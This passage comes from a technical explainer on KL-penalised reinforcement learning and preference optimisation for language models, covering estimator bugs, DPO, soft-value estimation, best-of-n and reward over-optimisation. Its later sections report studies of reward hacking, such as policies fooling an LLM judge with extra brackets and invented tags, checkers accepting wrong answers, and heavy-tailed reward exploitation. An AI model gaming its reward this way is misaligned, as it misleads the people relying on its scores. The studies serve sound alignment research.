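which contains both terms. Even when the sample is fresh and ρ equals 1, its gradient is ∇log π, which brings back the missing term. Zhang and Ba use the same trick for fresh samples, dividing π by a frozen copy of itself. The correction still works token by token, so it does not include the effect on later tokens.

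*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, uses this weighted K3 in GRPO. If π gives a token a probability of 0.001 and π0 gives it 0.1, the uncorrected gradient multiplies ∇log π by 1 − 100 = −99. With the correction, the multiplier is log(0.01), or about −4.6, when ρ is 1. According to the report, the large uncorrected multipliers make updates noisy and gradually degrade the model's output. DeepSeek varies the strength of the penalty by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

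Zhang and colleagues tested their corrected methods on Qwen3-4B. The best version reached 52.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 40.6% for GRPO and 47.4% for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. But their methods also reset the reference during training and clip large importance weights, so the scores don't show how much the corrected penalty contributed.

An exact correction for the whole answer would multiply the weights of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate every update. So Shah and colleagues tested the four settings without an exact correction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly how many updates the samples lag behind). They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10.

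In these runs, training was unstable without a penalty, with K1 in the loss, and with K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and the MATH model again scored higher on the final tests with K1 in the reward. So a small penalty against the starting model can help with stale samples, even though it does not directly measure drift from the sampler. In Ivison and colleagues' terminal tasks, however, such a penalty also lowered the reward.

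### When GRPO rescales the penalty

Moving K1 into the reward can cause a new error in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards for correctness are equal, and the total rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so a coefficient of 0.0001 has the same effect as 1.

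Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that rescaling the combined number changes the objective more generally, and they observed the collapse they had predicted from this. They instead compute the group's advantages from the original rewards, then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. This still accounts for a token's effect on later tokens and needs no extra pass through either model. In their main large-model experiment, on mathematical reasoning, it increased the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, with less drift than the usual penalty in the loss. RLOO avoids this rescaling problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

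### Checking an implementation

A developer can find most of these errors before starting an expensive run. The first test runs the actual training code on the one-token example, with all rewards set to zero, β = 1 and group normalisation off. The gradient should be 0.549, and ten thousand samples estimate it to within about 0.01. If the gradient is wrong, the table of rates above shows the likely mistake. Running the code on the two-token tree then shows whether it includes the effect on later tokens (0.731) or leaves it out (0.301). Shah and colleagues used a similar test with longer sequences of zeros and ones, in which each probability depends on the number of ones so far. Only K1 in the reward gave a gradient close to the exact value.

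After that, the developer should switch normalisation back on and double β. The penalty's gradient should double too. If it stays the same, the code is adding the penalty before it normalises.

The divergence to log during training is the one over whole answers. Lambert estimates it by sampling answers from the policy, scoring the same tokens under both models, and adding up the differences in log-probability for each answer. Averaging these sums over answers gives the K1 estimate. He adds that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

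Logging K1 is useful even if the penalty uses K3, because K1 can reveal samples from the wrong policy. If the tokens in the one-token example came from π0 instead of π, K1 would average −0.368, which is impossible for a divergence, while K3 would average a plausible 0.272. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes that K3 stays nonnegative on such tokens but no longer estimates either KL divergence. A common cause of this mismatch is generating at one sampling temperature and scoring at another.

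| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Raising β adds noise but does not slow the rise in divergence | K1 in the loss |
| Reward collapses with the penalty on but not with β = 0 | K3 in the reward |
| Training is stable, but a small test problem settles away from π* | K3 in the loss |
| K1 stays negative over many answers | Samples from a different policy than the one scored |
| K3 is close to zero while K1 is clearly positive | The policy has almost stopped writing some tokens that π0 favours |
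| Changing β has no effect when all answers in a group earn the same reward | Penalty added before group normalisation |

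## Cancelling, fitting or estimating the soft value

The gradient of J never involves the soft value. V is the same for every policy, and subtracting it from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of ∇log π is zero. Other methods skip the gradient of J and fit the formula for the target directly. Taking logs of that formula gives

β log( π*(y)/π0(y) ) = r(y) − V

This optimality condition holds for every answer, whoever wrote it, so a developer can take any set of scored answers, measure how far the current policy is from satisfying the equation, and reduce the error by regression. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the right-hand side is −0.559 for A, 0.441 for B and 1.441 for C. V is hard to compute because it is an average over everything the starting model might write, so these methods have to cancel it, fit it or estimate it.

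### Cancelling V with a second answer

V depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Subtracting the condition for one answer from the condition for another answer to the same prompt removes it:

r(y1) − r(y2) = β log( π*(y1)/π0(y1) ) − β log( π*(y2)/π0(y2) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this equation with the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. In that model, a person prefers y1 to y2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward, so a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. DPO replaces d with the right-hand side above, using the policy in training in place of π*. The loss for each comparison is minus the log of the probability of the choice the person made:

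loss = log( 1 + exp(−m) )

m = β log( π(chosen)/π0(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected)/π0(rejected) )

Training needs a dataset of comparisons and the two models' probabilities, but no reward model or sampling. The loss is lowest at π*, the policy that maximises J, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover all the answers, and the network can represent π*.

A real network usually can't represent π*, and the two methods can then produce very different policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest fit to the true reward among the rewards the network can express, and that how often each pair appears in the data determines what counts as close. In the paper's example, three equally likely answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers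 probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that the first is better, but this makes the second answer less likely even though it has the highest reward. With β = 1, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Comparisons mostly between the first and second answers would raise it to 1.20, and maximising J raises it to 1.42.

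Maximising J can't lower the average reward. The starting model's objective is just its average reward, and the best available policy scores at least as high even after subtracting a penalty that is never negative. (This assumes that the reward is accurate.)

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset, which absorbs the part of the reward that the network can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

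Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that DPO and the KL-regularised objective are equivalent only if π* itself gives the preferred answer of every pair the higher probability. This condition often fails. In the three-answer example at β = 1, people would prefer C to A 88% of the time, yet π* gives A nearly twice the probability of C. But the substitution behind DPO doesn't require π* to favour C. If 88% of the labels favour C, the loss for that pair is lowest when m = 2, which is the value π* gives. The equivalence fails if every label favours C, because the loss then keeps falling as m grows. This is a real problem, since many datasets have only one label per pair, but it comes from the labels and not from the starting model's preferences. Yang and colleagues also cite Fisch and colleagues (2024), in whose work DPO's implied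 rewards drift towards infinity and even preferred answers can end up with almost no probability.

When a reward function is available, the same cancellation works with numerical scores instead of choices. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to image generators. The model produces two images for a prompt, and training minimises the squared error between the two sides of the difference equation. The loss is zero only at the target policy. With 45 prompts, PRDP slightly outscored DDPO, a policy-gradient method (0.347 against 0.340 on one reward model, from a starting score of 0.286). With more than 100,000 prompts, DDPO failed but PRDP trained stably. PRDP still needed fresh samples and a limit on each update. Without the limit, the images soon turned into noise.

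### Fitting V as an intercept

Define an adjusted reward for each answer:

h(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y)/π0(y) )

By the optimality condition, h equals V for every answer when π = π*. Training can therefore try to make h constant without knowing the constant in advance. KL-regularized policy optimization (KLPO), Zhang's method, minimises the average of (h − c)² over both the policy and an unknown intercept c. For a fixed policy, the best intercept is the average of h, which is

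c = average reward under π0 + β KL(π0 || π)

because the average of −log(π/π0) under π0 is KL(π0 || π). What remains of the loss is the variance of h. In the three-answer example, c is 0.350 before training and rises to 0.350 + 0.209 = 0.559 at the target, where it equals V. Before then it is only a by-product of the fit. (KLPO uses the sampler as π0.)

In practice, the average runs over a group of answers to one prompt. The average squared distance from a group's mean is half the average squared difference between its members, counting all ordered pairs, so fitting the intercept within a group is equivalent to cancelling it between pairs. Gao and colleagues published the pairwise form in 2024 as REBEL. SPPO fits log-ratios to win rates instead of rewards, and GPO fits them to preference scores. Their practical versions fix the intercept at 1/2 and 0, respectively.

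With one answer per prompt, the group mean equals h for that answer, so the loss is zero for every policy and gives no training signal. One solution is to train a value network alongside the policy to predict the intercept, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024). KLPO's token-level version needs neither a second network nor a group. A token's advantage averages zero under the sampler, so the intercept at each partial answer is β times a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which can be computed directly or estimated from a few extra sampled tokens.

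The regression also needs no importance weights when the answers come from an older policy, because its gradient contains only the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.

Moonshot's recipe for Kimi K1.5 and K2 takes a shortcut. It replaces V with the average reward, which leaves out the KL term in the formula for c. In the three-answer example, the probabilities it asks for add up to 1.23, so no policy can satisfy it exactly. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the regression settles on. The result maximises J minus a second penalty, a multiple of the average under π0 of (π/π0 − 1)², which grows quickly when any answer's probability rises by a large factor. With rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, both the true target and the shortcut aim for high accuracy if the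 model often succeeds already, but they differ on hard problems:

| Success rate before the round | True target | With the average reward in place of V |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1% | almost 100% | 38% |

This caution seems to help. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 19.6% with the shortcut and 13.8% with GRPO, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% and 32.2%, respectively. GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO, matched the shortcut on the larger model but not on the smaller one.

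### Using the condition as a weight

Exponentiating the optimality condition gives the ratio π*(y)/π0(y) = exp((r(y) − V)/β). In the three-answer example, the ratios are 0.57 for A, 1.55 for B and 4.22 for C. Apart from a constant factor for each prompt, these ratios are the weights in Fan's reward-weighted supervised training, which minimises KL(π* || π). *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) traces the approach to reward-weighted regression, a robotics method from 2007.

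V scales all of a prompt's weights equally, so it has no effect on the best policy for that prompt. But leaving it out changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If β = 0.1 and one prompt's rewards are all higher by 1, that prompt counts about 22,000 times as much without V.

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward-weighted training beat DPO by an average of 7.16% on measures of helpfulness and harmlessness. The method was comparable to or better than GRPO and ran more than five times as fast.

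It is less clear that the reward weights produced the gain. An earlier version, *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (2025), estimates the normaliser for a prompt from the other answers in the training batch, most of which respond to different prompts. Each answer contributes its probability under the starting model, given the current prompt, times its exponentiated reward. A long answer to an unrelated question has a negligible probability and adds almost nothing, so the weight on the prompt's own answer is close to 1 whatever its reward. A very short answer can lower that weight, because it may be more probable than a long relevant one. If the software uses whole-answer probabilities, as the formula does, much of the training is ordinary supervised learning.

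### Estimating V from samples

The direct approach is to sample n answers from π0 and compute

V̂ = β log( average over the sample of exp(r/β) )

The quantity inside the logarithm is correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality V̂ is too low on average. With one sample, V̂ is that answer's reward, so its average is the average reward under π0. With more samples, the average of V̂ rises towards V.

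How quickly this happens depends on β. At β = 1 in the three-answer example, estimates from ten answers average about 0.52, not far below the true 0.559. At β = 0.25 they average 0.97, and the true value is 1.274. C now accounts for 91% of the sum that defines V, but a sample of ten contains no C 60% of the time:

| Sample of ten | V̂ at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 7 A, 3 B, no C | 0.71 |
| 6 A, 3 B, 1 C | 1.44 |

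A sample without C also gives the wrong training signal for B. With V̂ = 0.71, B's probability would have to rise to 3.2 times its value under π0 to satisfy the optimality condition. With the true V, it should fall to a third of its value under π0, because most of the probability should go to C.

Two applications of Jensen's inequality therefore work against each other here: one makes J a usable bound, and the other makes V hard to measure. The second also shows how many samples an accurate estimate takes. The variance of exp(r/β), relative to its squared average, is

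average under π* of π*(y)/π0(y) − 1

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so this variance is at least exp(KL(π* || π0)) − 1. The number of samples needed for a given relative error is proportional to the variance, so it grows at least exponentially with KL(π* || π0). In the three-answer example, a 10% relative error in the quantity inside the logarithm takes about 73 samples at β = 1 and about 1,570 at β = 0.25. When rewards follow a bell curve, the number grows faster still, as exp(2 KL), which is about 9 million at 8 nats.

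With rewards of 0 or 1 and a small β, the requirement means that the sample must include some correct answers, which takes at least about 1/p attempts if the model succeeds with probability p. Xu and colleagues find the same threshold in their error bounds. When they fitted a policy to an estimated V with 16 answers per prompt, training was very unstable and sometimes collapsed, even with a much larger coefficient than the average-reward version needed.

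Other methods get usable estimates of V by drawing more samples or changing the reference. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) computes V̂ for every prompt before training, using many answers from the starting model, and then regresses on fresh answers from the policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) estimates V from each group of answers and uses the sampler as the reference. As the sampler improves, correct answers become more common and the estimates more reliable. A smaller β moves the estimate from the group's average reward towards its highest reward, as it does with V itself.

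### Measuring the distance from the target

An estimate of V shows how much of the possible improvement training has achieved, which J alone can't. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the log of the normaliser the "absolute theoretical ceiling of performance under the KL constraint". Rearranging the gap identity gives

KL(π || π*) = ( V − J(π) ) / β

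Suppose a model solved a problem 10% of the time before training, with rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.2. Then V is 0.551. If the trained model solves it 80% of the time at a measured divergence of 2.2 nats, J is 0.8 − 0.44 = 0.36, and the policy is 0.96 nats from its target. Of that gap, 0.12 nats come from succeeding less often than the target's 94%, and the other 0.84 come from changes that don't affect the reward. More training on the same objective should undo those changes, if the network and the optimiser allow it.

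V is harder to estimate from π0 for a reward model, but a developer can estimate it from the trained policy's own answers. Zhang and Ba weight each answer by π0/π before averaging exp(r/β), as in the second line of the original derivation. With one answer, the estimate's expected value is exactly J(π), and larger groups raise it towards V. The estimate becomes less noisy as the policy approaches π*, where every weighted term is the same.

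The terms are also identical for a policy that has collapsed. In the three-answer example, "always C" gives an estimate of −0.996 however many answers it writes. That equals its J, so the gap appears to be zero when it is really 1.555. Samples from π0 would reveal the error, because even a single A has a reward of 0, so both estimates are worth computing. Both underestimate the soft value on average, so a large difference between either one and J is good evidence that the policy is far from its target, but a small difference is only weak evidence that it is close.

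### Sampling the target without training

A developer who knows the highest possible reward can draw exact samples from π* without knowing V. The developer samples an answer from π0, keeps it with probability exp((r − highest reward)/β), and otherwise tries again. This takes exp((highest reward − V)/β) attempts on average, which is 4.2 in the three-answer example at β = 1 and 18 at β = 0.25.

Best-of-n is more popular because its cost is fixed. The earlier formula for its divergence is exact when no two answers tie, and it is easy to derive. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. Under π0, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of n multiplies an answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u among the chosen answers is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

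KL(best-of-n || π0) = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The number of answers needed therefore grows exponentially with the divergence, as it does for estimating V.

Best-of-n sampling does not produce π*, because it depends only on how answers rank. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.464 nats and an average reward of 0.945. The target policy with the same divergence averages 0.994, because it also depends on the gaps between rewards, and the gap between B and C is as large as the gap between A and B. Ignoring the size of the gaps can also be an advantage, since an outlying score has no more influence than any other top score.

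Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n produces in n. They minimise the divergence of the policy from the best-of-n distribution, and prove that their objective is at least

(n − 1) × average under π of log u − KL(π || π0)

This is the usual KL-penalized objective with β = 1 and (n − 1) log u as the reward. Without ties, its target policy is exactly best-of-n. If the fraction u is estimated from samples, the log of the estimate is too low on average, again because of Jensen's inequality.

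They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Best-of-n itself gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Among the trained models, the variational version produced half of the results that no other model beat on both measures, more than DPO or PPO with the usual penalty.

For long tasks, best-of-n wastes effort on trajectories that have already gone wrong. The method of Hwang and colleagues, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, avoids this by dropping them early. Each trajectory's weight is the exponential of the increase in its soft value (in units of β) plus any reward already received. With enough trajectories and exact soft values, the weighted set converges to π*. Their network only approximates the soft value, however, and the reported score is that of the best trajectory at the end. The comparison is therefore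 between two ways of finding one good trajectory among 15:

| Task | Model | Best-of-15 | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments | GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting in a game | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| Crafting in a game | GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In the last case, the stronger model already succeeded so often that there was little to gain, and the value network had few varied examples to learn from. Hwang and colleagues suspect the network discarded trajectories that would have succeeded. On the science tasks, GPT-4.1 mini with this method scored 0.673 for $0.06, while GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 scored 0.533 for $0.18.

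## Checking whether the penalty guards against errors in the reward

The inequality V ≥ J(π) holds for any reward function, including a badly wrong one. Suppose the reward model in the three-answer example gives C a reward of 2 when its true reward is −2. Training at β = 1 still raises the objective from 0.350 to 0.559 and closes the gap between J(π) and V, but the average true reward falls from 0.15 to −0.03.

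The derivation proves that J is a lower bound on the soft value of the learned reward. People who rely on the penalty also need a policy close to π0 to keep the true reward high. The derivation doesn't prove this, because it depends on the errors in the learned reward. The earlier guarantee against an adversary who alters the reward is little help here, because this error is far outside the adversary's budget. The guaranteed true reward of π* therefore falls from 0.559 to −0.74. Developers don't know the true reward during training, so they can't calculate that fall and have to find out by experiment how far a policy can move before the errors matter.

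### Experiments with a "gold" reward model

Such an experiment needs a true reward for a very large number of answers, and human judgements are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

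As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline came later. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

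The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is fairly flat around the peak. A run that goes to twice the best KL loses 8% of the peak gain, and one that goes to four times loses 39%. At 7.4 times the best KL, the whole gain is gone.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same, and training settled at a smaller divergence. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping". But the penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same divergence. The theory predicts this, because π* has the highest average learned reward of any policy at its divergence, and that average includes the learned reward's errors.

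They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and note that PPO's limit on each update already slows the growth of the KL divergence.

### Is it only early stopping?

More recent experiments suggest that the penalty can do more. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model fitted to preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final answers. The other two, used for GSM8K math problems, were a small language model that compared each solution with the correct answer and an ordinary automatic check.

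| Reward and size of model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
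| Automatic check, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the rest give accuracy. The penalty helped wherever the policy could fool the scorer, but with the automatic check it did not help or did harm. In the reward-model runs, the penalised policies did better even though the unpenalised ones had the benefit of early stopping. The judge runs are weaker evidence that the penalty does better than early stopping. Without regularisation, the smaller model's true accuracy peaked early, before it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, so early stopping would have avoided some of the damage.

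The method in the last column replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the learned reward, where a small change to the policy would lose a lot of reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that narrow peaks are often errors, and prove a version of this for a simplified policy with continuous actions. They acknowledge that the method could fail if the reward model overrates a broad range of answers.

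They also found that the divergence alone does not determine the true reward. On a summarisation task, periodically resetting the reference gave a higher score from the gold model than any fixed coefficient they tried, although the two approaches have the same optimum when β is adjusted to match. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

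No single divergence is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. With the entropy bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no immediate collapse. With the KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed stable and close to its reference model.

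Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Quality still declined after correcting for answer length.

### How much divergence the data can support

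A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much more. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a policy with a divergence of K nats that learned from M comparisons, they prove that

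gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

Here p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the ceiling derived earlier for normally distributed rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, under the independence assumption, provide no information about any others. Increasing the divergence beyond roughly log(pM) therefore brings no further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by only 2.3 nats.

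To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, and both fitted far better than M or its square root.

This rule describes how the useful divergence grows with data, but it doesn't give developers its value in a training run. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting samples from the reference, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for the same gain. The theorem also shows only that extra divergence is useless, so it doesn't explain why the gold score falls.

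Another option is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, if the fitted constants stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

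### Wrong answers that pass the check

With a verifiable reward, the usual error is a wrong answer that the check accepts. At the optimum, the penalty doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because two answers with the same reward keep their starting odds relative to each other at every β. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 8% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time. One in five accepted answers is then wrong, both before training and under the target policy. As β falls toward zero, the measured success rate approaches 100%, while the true rate approaches 80%.

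In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how gradient training changes the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They used 64 multiplication problems and a network small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The check accepted one wrong answer per problem, and before training about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all problems had the same one, the share averaged 16% but ranged from 2% to 56% between runs, and a higher learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points.

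The difference arises because all the problems share the network's parameters. When the check rejects an answer on most problems, training on them also makes that answer less likely on the one problem where the check accepts it. If the check accepts the answer on every problem, training on any of them makes it more likely on the others too. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 brought the share back to its starting value. For wrong answers specific to one problem, this undid progress, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Some of that loss comes from the target's lower success rate at this β, which would occur even with a perfect check. The network is tiny and the researchers planted the errors, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models.

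### When a few extreme scores dominate

The penalty can also fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores under π0 falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(r/β) under π0 is then infinite at every β, so the soft value V is infinite and places no limit on J. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from π0.

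Suppose the probability under π0 of a reward above t is 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average reward is 2. Only one answer in a hundred million scores above 10,000, but those answers average 20,000. Now raise their total probability to 1% and scale down the rest to match:

KL = 0.01 × log( 0.01/10⁻⁸ ) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 = 0.128 nats

The average reward rises to 202. Using a higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

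| Threshold | Probability above it under π0 | New probability | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 0.13 | 202 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 202 |

If the extreme scores are errors, the policy has learned nothing useful. At least 99% of its answers come from the starting model's usual range, so their quality is the same as before, even though the measured reward is a hundred times higher.

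This can't happen if the reward is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.128 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.51. Putting 1% of the probability above 10,000 would require a divergence of about 500,000 nats.

A real reward model has a highest score, so its soft value is finite, but the bound can still be useless. If the highest score is 10,000 and the starting model reaches it once in a hundred million answers, V at β = 1 is at least 9,981.

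Kwa and colleagues also prove that the target's average true reward grows without limit as β falls, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. The factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so if both are normally distributed, the average of each rises by its variance divided by β. If the two variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real at every β, and the average true reward never declines as β falls.

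To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. Giving the best one they found a probability of 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by 5.2 standard deviations.

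So heavy tails probably don't explain why true quality falls in ordinary training on human preferences. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. The evidence is limited because 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and one search method may miss the highest scores. Other rewards may well have heavy tails. Trading profits have them, and capping those profits would teach an agent to ignore very large losses.

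Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created the problem deliberately in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking but stretches the extremes. With a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Penalties based on a Rényi divergence gave steadier results. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average under π of π/π0, so it is large when any answer's probability increases by a huge factor, even if the answer stays rare. It would be 9.2 nats for both rows of the table above. The paper's guarantee still requires tails lighter than the 1/t² in this example.

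### When the reference is only an imitation

Staying close to π0 protects against bad behaviour only if π0 itself avoids it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a weak reference policy limits how good the trained policy can be, and that lowering β to escape this limit lets the trained policy exploit errors in the reward.

Even a good imitation of trustworthy people can be a poor reference. Suppose they would never take some harmful action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a million because the training data don't rule it out. The KL divergence of a policy that always takes the action is then only 13.8 nats from the model, although it is infinite from the people themselves.

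*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen over long tasks too. An ideal Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about how people behave. If it gives weight w to the hypothesis that people will act in a certain way from now on, a policy that acts that way has a total divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w), however many actions follow. In an unfamiliar situation, simple behaviours keep substantial weight because no past data contradict them, and maximising reward can be a simple behaviour. More training data helps very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Language models only approximate this ideal, but when Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned one, they found bad but not catastrophic behaviour of the predicted kind.

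### Which way uncertainty should count

Developers can often get some idea of where a reward model is unreliable by training several copies and seeing where their scores disagree. Each answer then has a distribution of rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two ways to reduce that distribution to a single number.

The first follows from the Bayesian reading, in which exp(r/β) is the probability that an answer is "optimal". If r is uncertain, one averages this probability over the possible rewards, and the effective reward is

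β × log( average of exp(r/β) )

By Jensen's inequality this is at least the average reward, so uncertainty counts in an answer's favour. The second imagines an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards and pays β per nat for doing so. The effective reward is then

−β × log( average of exp(−r/β) )

which is never above the average. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the two formulas give m + σ²/(2β) and m − σ²/(2β).

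Suppose answers A and B are equally likely under π0 and β = 0.5. A is certain to earn 1, while B earns 0.9 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Effective reward of B | Odds of B against A under the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Average only | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cautious | 0.65 | 0.50 |

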